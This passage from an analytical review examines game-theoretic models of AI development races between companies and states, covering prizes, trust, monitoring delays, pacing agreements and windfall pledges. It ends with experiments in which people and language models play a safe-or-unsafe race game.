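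Polborn's formula exaggerates the benefit of extra players when a small lead is decisive. It rules out small increases in power but not larger jumps, which can be worthwhile when there are many rivals. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster and a player 10 percent more powerful than a single rival wins about 95 percent of the time. The last column also rules out larger jumps.

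| Players | Disaster risk, published formula | Disaster risk, larger jumps ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

These are the risks in the best equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which no player shows any restraint, because a single cautious player wouldn't make anyone safer.

The finding also assumes that no newcomer is more eager than the most eager existing player, whose preferences set everyone's level. In a less decisive version of the example, the risk is 7 percent with two players and about 5 percent with five, but about 9 percent if one of the five values the prize twice as highly. A larger group of companies is more likely to include such a player.

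### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the incentives. It models companies as they progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

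A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough. Let r be the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize as a share of what all n companies stand to gain. The required reduction in cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of disaster, is

nr + κ(n − 1)π

If one rule set the same pace for everyone, the required reduction would be only r. A racing company requires a larger reduction for two reasons. First, it counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement by (n − 1)r. Second, a head start takes the prize from rivals, which raises it by κ(n − 1)π. With three companies, r is 0.25 percent a month, the ignored danger adds 0.5 percentage points and the prize adds 7.5. A racing company therefore requires a reduction of 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what the common rule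 requires.

| Three companies | Research share of computing power | Duration | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already count all the danger they add, this closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average is 65 percent across the two possible orders of making these changes. The two incentives reinforce each other because a company that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize.

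These sizes describe a scenario and are not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets κ so that racing companies choose a 50 percent research share, and attributes to the prize whatever part of the gap the other incentives don't account for. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the prize's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent.

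With κ fixed at its baseline value, the risk is 53 percent for two companies, 75 percent for three and 81 percent for four or five. Each company has its own computing power, so this increase doesn't depend on dividing a shared pool. The figures assume that an extra company doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given pace. If each company adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down as their number grows. Gan finds the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five companies.

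Gan also finds that more safety research reduces racing risk less than it seems to, because companies respond by speeding up. If every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54 percent. If just one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all companies published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Real disclosures are late and incomplete, so they would have a weaker effect.

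### Rushing to deploy or waiting to learn

A company can also let a rival take the risk of deploying first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy in either of two periods. Deployment reveals whether a firm's technology is safe. A firm that waits can test its system privately and watch what happens to its rival. A firm that deploys a safe product early keeps more than half the market if the other firm enters later.

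When private tests work perfectly, waiting is best for the two firms together whenever immediate deployment loses money on average. One firm may still rush for market share. Let E be the expected profit from a single period of untested deployment, which is negative, k the early firm's later market share and S the probability that both technologies are safe. If both periods count equally, a firm whose rival waits gains from rushing when

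S(k − ½) > −E

Suppose that each technology has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, that an unsafe one costs five times what a safe one earns in a period, and that the early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. E is then −0.2. If the risks are independent, S is 0.64 and the left side is 0.19, so a firm has no reason to rush while its rival waits. If the technologies share exactly the same risk, S rises to 0.8 and the left side to 0.24, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to rush.

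The early lead is worth most when the rival's product is also safe, because an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway. Similar technologies therefore make a rush more likely. Fear of missing out can also cause a rush. In the example with independent risks, a firm that expects its rival to deploy early should do the same to avoid losing market share, so there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush.

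When private tests are poor, similarity also lets a firm learn more about its own system from a rival's experience. Each firm may then wait for the other to experiment, even if their joint profits would be higher if both deployed early. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from rushing to deploying early too little, and then to correctly not deploying early at all.

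Companies that share staff and methods probably have more similar systems than states that develop AI in secret, which would make the companies more likely to rush. Companies can also see a rival's public failures more easily than such states can, which would make waiting more useful. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so it fits serious but recoverable accidents better than a permanent loss of control.

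### Near and distant races

*To regulate or not*, by Han and colleagues, presents an evolutionary model in which teams earn money in every round as well as from a final prize. A reckless team saves the cost of safety and moves s times as fast as a safe one, but it may be caught and lose that round's income. With probability p, it also suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. In the baseline, this setback hurts only the reckless team, whereas most race models assume a shared disaster.

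When the prize is near and large, it outweighs the income from each round. If all N teams are safe, each can expect 1/N of the prize. A safe team gets none of it if anyone is reckless, while the reckless teams divide it among themselves. Suppose each possible number of reckless rivals is equally likely. Safety then has the higher average payoff only if

p > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

The teams would do better collectively if all were safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, that threshold is 33 percent, but recklessness has the higher average payoff until p reaches 78 percent with two teams, 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. Adding teams therefore widens the range of p in which recklessness spreads against their common interest.

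In a distant race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. In one example, two teams share a market worth 4 per round, with a safety cost of 1 and the same speed advantage of 1.5. If a reckless team has an even chance of being caught in each round, safety has the higher average payoff at any p. If nobody is ever caught, recklessness has the higher payoff when p is below about 64 percent. The dilemma can also reverse, because with an even chance of being caught, safety spreads even when p is below a third and both teams would earn more by taking risks. A rule that helps in a near race could therefore hold back useful experiments in a distant one.

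### Pledges to share a windfall

A windfall clause is a pledge by developers to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a pledge to the 2013 model. The pledge reduces the difference between winning and losing, which lowers enmity.

On the 2013 scale, the winner's advantage is e. If every company promises to donate a share w of that advantage to outside causes, a safe win is worth 1 − we, apart from any value the company sees in the donation. Rescaling the payoffs so that a safe win is worth 1 again gives an effective enmity of

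e(1 − w)/(1 − we)

If the winner instead divides the same amount among the n − 1 losers, enmity falls further, because losing also becomes less bad. The table shows both pledges applied to the 2013 formula for five companies with public information and μ = 1, when the winner gives away half its advantage.

| Enmity before the pledge | Risk with no pledge | Half donated to outsiders | Half divided among losers |
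|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 54% | 45% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 78% |

Donations don't help when competitors are fully hostile, because they make winning less valuable but leave losing as bad as a disaster. Two fully hostile states could remove their enmity by dividing the winner's whole advantage equally, but this would be hard if the advantage is mostly military power.

A pledge can benefit the company that makes it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second company. If all the companies promise to donate half, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.45 even after the donation, and the second company's rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

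The second company has to promise a donation too, however, because a donation promised only by the leader wouldn't make the second company less tempted to undercut the leader. A promise by the leader to share with the losers would reduce that temptation. Either promise must also remain enforceable after someone has won, when the winner has the most to gain by breaking it.

### How far numbers alone can raise the risk

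The models with budgets and profits can also be used to compare five companies at an enmity of 0.2 with two states at an enmity of 1. The figures below are new calculations, which assume that companies and states have the same technology and information. Those for the resource example assume plentiful resources, and those for Polborn's model use the less decisive contest.

| Model | Five companies, e = 0.2 | Two states, e = 1 |
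|---|---|---|
| Resource example | 14% | 33% |
| Polborn | 11% | 60% |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | about 33% | a little under 75% |

The two states are more dangerous than the companies in all three models. In the resource example, companies at an enmity of 0.2 never become as dangerous as the states, however many there are, because the risk levels off at 17 percent. In Polborn's model, adding companies at that enmity lowers the risk. In Gan's, about 25 companies would be as dangerous as the two states, mainly because each would ignore nearly all the danger it adds.

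The number of companies matters more when they already have a lot to lose. In the baseline of Gan's model, the prize is worth three times what a company keeps if it loses, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 on the 2013 scale. Three such companies are slightly more dangerous than two fully hostile states. Removing one company lowers their risk from 75 to 53 percent. Reducing enmity to 0.5 instead lowers it slightly more, to 49 percent.

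In both the resource example and Gan's model, risk rises with the number of competitors even when each has its own budget, as two states do, instead of drawing on a fixed pool of resources. A fixed pool matters more for merger policy. When two companies that draw on the same chips and engineers merge, the new company can use their combined resources for safety as well as speed. But if one of two rival states left the race, the other would not get its budget.

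## Models with choices over time: seeing a rival stop and trusting it to

In most of the models so far, competitors choose their safety or speed before they can see what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's two papers model a race as it unfolds, so a firm can stop or slow down and its rival can respond. In these papers, the important information is about a rival's conduct and intentions, not its capability.

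In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again. Its profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard rate, depends on how far the frontier has moved. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits they have.

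### Why immediate observation puts a ceiling on the race

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to go on. A little more progress raises its profit by some percentage but puts all its future profit at risk. It should continue only while

growth rate of profit from its own progress > hazard rate

The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival, at the same level, had just stopped.

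If firms see each other's stops immediately, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, rather than race on alone. Stopping therefore ends the danger, while continuing would bring more danger and a stronger rival. Fudenberg and Koh also find a floor for the frontier, which always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started.

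They note in a footnote that the argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it stop. Each later firm knows the same about its own stop, until only the last firm remains, and it prefers to stop.

A race that runs to the ceiling can still be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress makes its product more valuable and takes customers from its rival. When two firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2, where γ measures how strongly market shares respond to a lead. With n level firms, the last term becomes γ(1 − 1/n), because rivals then hold more of the market. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The table gives the total disaster risk, calculated from these values, if the race runs to the ceiling.

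| Response of market shares (γ) | Firms decide jointly | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 39% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 78% | 89% |

γ acts like enmity because it determines how much a firm gains at its rivals' expense. Two fierce rivals (γ = 1) accept more danger than five mild ones (γ = 0.2), even though the firms in both cases can see everything their rivals do. Observation limits the race, but the firms still take more risk than they would choose together.

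The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If advanced technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, a firm that stops avoids only the increase in danger. It then compares the growth rate of its profit with

(rate at which the hazard rises) / (discount rate + hazard rate)

In the example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, so two firms with γ = 1, whose profits grow at 0.8, never have a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose". They add that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume after stopping. Threats to resume could then support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

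### When news of a stop travels slowly

Until its rival notices, a firm that has stopped falls behind and remains exposed to disaster, because the frontier keeps moving.

In the paper's example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β = 0.25. The discount rate is r = 0.1. The hazard rate is λ = 1, so if the unit of time is a year, a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Because the hazard rate is higher than α, the ceiling is at the start, and firms that observe each other without delay would stop at once.

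In years of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop immediately and about 1.2 if both race forever. If it stops and its rival never does, it gets about 0.7. Stopping first beats racing forever only if news arrives at a rate above

rα/(λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 here, meaning an average delay of less than 15 years. With a longer delay, endless racing and stopping together are both equilibria, so slow news allows certain disaster but doesn't force it.

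A maximum average delay of fifteen years is long when a disaster takes one year on average. The firm that stops needs only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival notices in time, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. The maximum is shorter when firms are less patient and the danger is smaller. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.6, it is 28 months.

In this formula, restraint is easier when a rival's progress does more harm (a higher β), because a firm that races forever suffers that harm throughout, while one that stops suffers it only until its rival notices. Restraint is harder when a firm gains more from its own progress (a higher α). Hostility can therefore make stopping harder or easier for a state, depending on whether it makes the state want to get ahead or fear being left behind.

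When news travels faster than the limit in this example, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains a small lead. The resulting wait is short, because a shorter delay in detection makes the lead smaller, while each extra month of racing still harms both firms about as much. In general, Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the average distance the frontier goes past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

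### Low, intermediate and high trust

These results assume complete trust. At lower levels, each firm allows some probability that its rival will never stop, whatever happens.

Firms can then end the race in two ways. They can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope that its rival will notice and follow. Stopping together usually takes less trust, because a willing rival stops at the same moment and neither firm has to wait for news that the other has stopped.

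The two thresholds in the table follow from the paper's formulas and the rates in its example.

| Average delay before a rival notices | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster if trust is below | Endless racing is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

With a delay of two years and trust below 9 percent, no firm ever stops. Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms might stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 percent, a firm that expected endless racing would do better to stop first.

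High trust makes endless racing between two willing firms unlikely but not always impossible. With a two-year delay, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most 4 percent in any equilibrium if trust is 50 percent, and at most 0.06 percent if trust is 90 percent. These limits fall with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

The thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme and racing is worth little. They don't measure how often restraint succeeds. If either firm is the type that never stops, the frontier keeps moving and disaster is certain, even if the other firm trusts it and stops on the first day. When each firm has a 50 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that both are willing is only 25 percent.

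### Why faster news can first make things worse

More transparency helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also reduces the downside of racing until the rival's stop is confirmed. A firm that waits for confirmation avoids being the only one to stop, but it adds danger until the news arrives.

In the example, willing firms with 8 percent trust can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes four years on average, because waiting for confirmation is so dangerous. Once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it can confirm that the other has stopped. Since both do this, neither stops, and the race ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months, which again rules out endless racing.

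So a modest improvement in monitoring can remove the only peaceful outcome possible at the firms' level of trust, but only if that level is intermediate. With 20 percent trust and a two-year delay, faster news would never end the firms' restraint.

The result relies on firms being able to keep to a stopping date without seeing each other stop. If outside inspectors confirmed both stops on that date, there would be no period in which one firm could race while its rival had stopped, and the temptation to wait would disappear. The paper doesn't model inspectors, but in its terms they would replace a slow signal with an immediate one.

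### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from zero to a maximum, and they can resume after a pause. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. If the firms pause, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

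Pacing here means both firms advance along the threshold at speed g, and racing means both go at top speed. A race gets further ahead of safety as it continues, so its hazard rate may keep rising. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger with the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. If the hazard rate above the threshold is constant, the effective hazard equals that rate.

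Two comparisons decide the outcome. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), where α is again the gain from a firm's own progress and β the harm from its rival's. Both prefer pacing if the effective hazard is higher than that. But a firm whose rival races regardless gives up (1 − g)α by pacing, because the rival's progress harms it either way. It prefers to race unless the effective hazard exceeds this larger amount. There are therefore three regions:

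- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The regions apply to strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold. Even if firms can make threats based on past behaviour, they can't sustain permanent pacing in the lowest region, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does.

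Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit by α = 20 percent a year, its rival's progress at top speed lowers it by β = 10 percent, the discount rate is r = 30 percent, and the safe pace is half of top speed (g = 1/2). (These rates come from one of the paper's examples, which uses ten years as its unit of time.) The boundaries are then 5 and 10 percent a year. With a constant hazard rate λ, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) years of current profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) years. If a leader paces permanently while a distant laggard races, the leader gets 1/(r + β − gα) years of current profit.

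| Hazard rate above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, laggard races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | Racing only |
| 9% a year | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At 4 percent, the firms race because the danger is too small to justify slower growth. At 9 percent, each would prefer that they slow down together, but a leader that slowed down alone would get 3.3 instead of 3.4. At 12 percent, slowing down is worthwhile even if a rival never does.

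Faster safety research helps because firms give up less speed by pacing. If safety research moved at three quarters of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, and firms facing a hazard rate of 4 percent could sustain pacing. Greater patience also helps if the hazard rises during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

Firms may refuse to wait if their capabilities are too far ahead of safety. At a hazard rate of 9 percent, two evenly matched firms that follow the pacing strategy will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it needs longer, they race, because they would lose growth during a long pause and still be exposed to disaster. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

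### How a deployment lag undermines pacing

In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden internal systems, a release reveals a firm's progress after a fixed lag of L years. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race for L years before its rival responds. By then the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close if both race from then on.

With a constant hazard rate, breaking the agreement is worth

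(1 − exp(−aL))/a + exp(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The part with a covers the years before the rival responds, and the part with b covers the race afterwards. Pacing survives if this is no more than the value of joint pacing, which is 4.0 in the worked case. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
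|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

A lag of a few months thus matters mainly when pacing is already barely worthwhile. At 6 percent, pacing fails if the lag is one year. Below 5 percent it fails however short the lag is, and at 10 percent or more it works with a lag of any length.

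Firms could shorten the lag by letting outsiders see their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded" evaluators, such as METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems. If such an evaluator reported internal progress as it happened, breaking the agreement would bring an immediate response.

In the model, internal systems bring neither profit nor danger until release. This assumption probably understates the problem. If a firm's internal systems can cause a disaster, its rival shares the danger during the lag without knowing about it. If those systems speed up the firm's research, a hidden lead could also grow faster than L(1 − g).

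### Fast news for companies, slow news for states

Both papers have only two players, and their extension to states is tentative. We can compare companies and states by giving them different delays. Suppose that, on average, two companies notice each other's stops after three months and two states after two years. These delays are assumptions. For both pairs, let the discount rate be 0.3 and the hazard rate 0.6 a year, with α and β as in the trust example.

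| Setting | Average delay | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster if trust is below | Endless racing is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 3 months | 35% | 35% |
| Two states | 2 years | 64% | 90% |

The states need much more trust than the companies, and they probably have less. A government that would prefer a shared disaster to its rival's victory behaves like the type that never stops, so very high enmity would appear in this model as low trust. Even a government that fears disaster may doubt that its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a joint pause depends on each state fearing disaster enough, and a state can't observe its rival's fear directly.

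Somewhat better spying might not help. At 65 percent trust, the states could agree to stop together if news of a rival stopping took two years on average to arrive. If it took 20 months, each would rather wait and check, and both would race to disaster. Stopping first would be worthwhile only if the delay fell below about 14 months.

So the states' race is more dangerous when they don't know what a rival is doing, although in the 2013 model not knowing capabilities made it safer. Intelligence services can't easily provide one kind of information without the other, because an inspector who checks that a laboratory has halted its largest training runs will probably also learn how far it had got.

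States may also need to detect cheating faster the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but can each still advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating laggard needs less and less time to catch the halted leader. In the paper's main example, the laggard starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later.

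The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement fails once monitoring costs more than either country gains from it, which in the example happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, there is no agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

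These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a long pause needs monitoring that improves during the pause. Gan compares his result with the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, which would run past all of these dates. His monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might reveal. Losing those secrets could matter more to rival states than the resources spent.

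Competitors that are closer in capability have less time to respond to a breach. If the laggard in Gan's model had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Companies may notice a rival's breach sooner than states would, but they also have less time to act on it if they are closer in capability.

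### When any one of five companies can spoil restraint

If companies observe each other's moves immediately and trust each other fully, the argument for a ceiling holds for any number of companies, because each knows that the next will respond. The argument fails if even one company's response is in doubt. If four companies stop and the fifth never does, the frontier keeps moving, and in *Racing to Ruin* the danger depends only on the frontier.

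By a rough calculation, five companies need about 77 percent trust in each rival, compared with 35 percent for two. Suppose each company is willing to stop with probability p, independently of the others. All four of a company's rivals are then willing with probability p⁴. If the company treats them as a single rival that stops only if all four do, p⁴ must reach the two-company threshold of 0.35, so p must be about 0.77. This 77 percent is more than the 64 percent two states would need for any chance of stopping together, but less than the 90 percent at which endless racing is no longer an equilibrium for them.

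| Chance that each competitor is willing to stop | Both of two are willing | All five are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 77% | 59% | 27% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% |

Two companies that are each 77 percent likely to be willing to hold back have about the same chance of joint restraint as five that are each 90 percent likely. Companies therefore need a large advantage in trust to make up for their greater number.

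The calculation leaves out effects that could raise or lower the chance that all five companies stop. Four rivals take longer to notice a stop than one does, because all four have to notice it. If each takes three months on average, the last takes a little over six. A company that sees one rival stop must also guess whether the other three will. But the companies' attitudes are probably not independent. A shared scare or a common regulator could make all five willing to stop at once, which would make the chance that they all stop much higher than p⁵.

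Public promises may raise trust only slightly. Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too, but a company that never meant to stop could say the same. Frequent checks would be more convincing, since such a company would fail them.

If one company slows down alone, the others may not follow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals respond to a small cut in one company's research by slowing down only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times what a company keeps if it loses, where n is the number of companies. Any prize is large enough when there are two companies, but with five it must be more than 15 times what a loser keeps, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.94 on the 2013 scale. If one of five mildly hostile companies held back a little, the other four would therefore speed up slightly. A pledge by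 all five to adopt a slower common pace would not hold without enforcement, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

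## Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that competitors work out and make their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do in a simplified race by having pairs of participants play a game based on the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote.

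### The race game

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random, with each participant playing a company. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk alongside their own. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

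In every round, players earned more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. At the end, the player in front won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished behind faced no risk.

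The paper's formulas give these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, a player does better choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does better matching its rival, so with only these two strategies there are two equilibria, one where both players are always safe and one where both are always unsafe.

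### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

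The researchers added the 10 percent risk treatment after the first participants had behaved differently from the original model. In that treatment, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two treatments is significant in simple comparisons (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02) but not in the main regressions. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at 10 percent risk, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent risk.

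The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions failed. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. In the table, a positive coefficient means a higher chance of choosing Unsafe. The last column shows the type of regression the researchers preregistered.

| Predictor | Main regression | With first-round choice added | Preregistered type |
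|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step of lead, if both had chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Change in the effect of a lead if the player had chosen Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |

The effect of the rival's behaviour is the stronger finding. For a player who had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Since the researchers matched players at random, some of the similarity within a pair probably comes from the players copying each other, and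 the baseline would hide that part of the effect.

The finding about race position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the three regressions, and it applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The coefficients in the middle column add up to +0.17 for a player who had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival and about +0.2 when both had chosen Unsafe, so players with a bigger lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe in those cases. Without these interactions, the overall coefficient for a lead is also positive, but not significant.

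Choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so players who are reckless throughout will tend to be leaders. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients are associations and do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

Even if falling behind clearly made players choose Unsafe more often, fear would not have to be the reason. Unsafe earns more in every round, and only a winner or tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gives up nothing by choosing it. The laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gamble for a different reason. They share in any disaster they cause, but they expect defeat to be nearly as bad.

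### Four strategies fitted to the data

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain the results, with four strategies that spread by imitation. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their choice. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous choice.

Always Safe is never an equilibrium in this model. A rival that opens with Unsafe and then copies its opponent will choose Unsafe only once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize at little risk. When imitation strongly favours higher earnings, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent and Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent. Nearly all choices are still Unsafe at 60 percent, because two players who both use Conditionally Antisocial Safe copy each other's Unsafe opening move for the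 rest of the race.

At 90 percent, Conditionally Safe takes over and Unsafe choices almost disappear. Against a reckless rival, this strategy stays half a step behind, so it never wins and never risks its earnings. This works only because the setback affects only the winner, and it would give no protection against a disaster that also hurts the loser.

The participants did not behave like this, since they chose Unsafe just as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent. The researchers get a better fit by adding a lot of noise. In their best-fitting version, people switch strategy at random 5 percent of the time. Otherwise, a person comparing two strategies has only a 62 percent chance of adopting the one that earns 50 units more, where a coin toss would give 50 percent.

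That makes the fit weak evidence for the four strategies. If people picked among the four at random, half of all choices would be Unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image in the set. The observed rates of 56 to 64 percent are not far from this. The conditional strategies have better support from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people respond to their rivals in a similar way in many experiments.

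### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game with two to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study is not fully independent of the first. The two-player comparison covers seven "endpoints", which are specific model versions that companies offer through their services.

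Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, but individuals varied far more than repeated runs of most of the models.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last move did little to predict its choices. In a statistical model of each population's decisions, that move carried 7 percent of the predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano and 48 percent for people. It carried 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet chose Unsafe much less often than people did.

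Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They ran their main test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up the payoff of a round without error. But it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules were the same.

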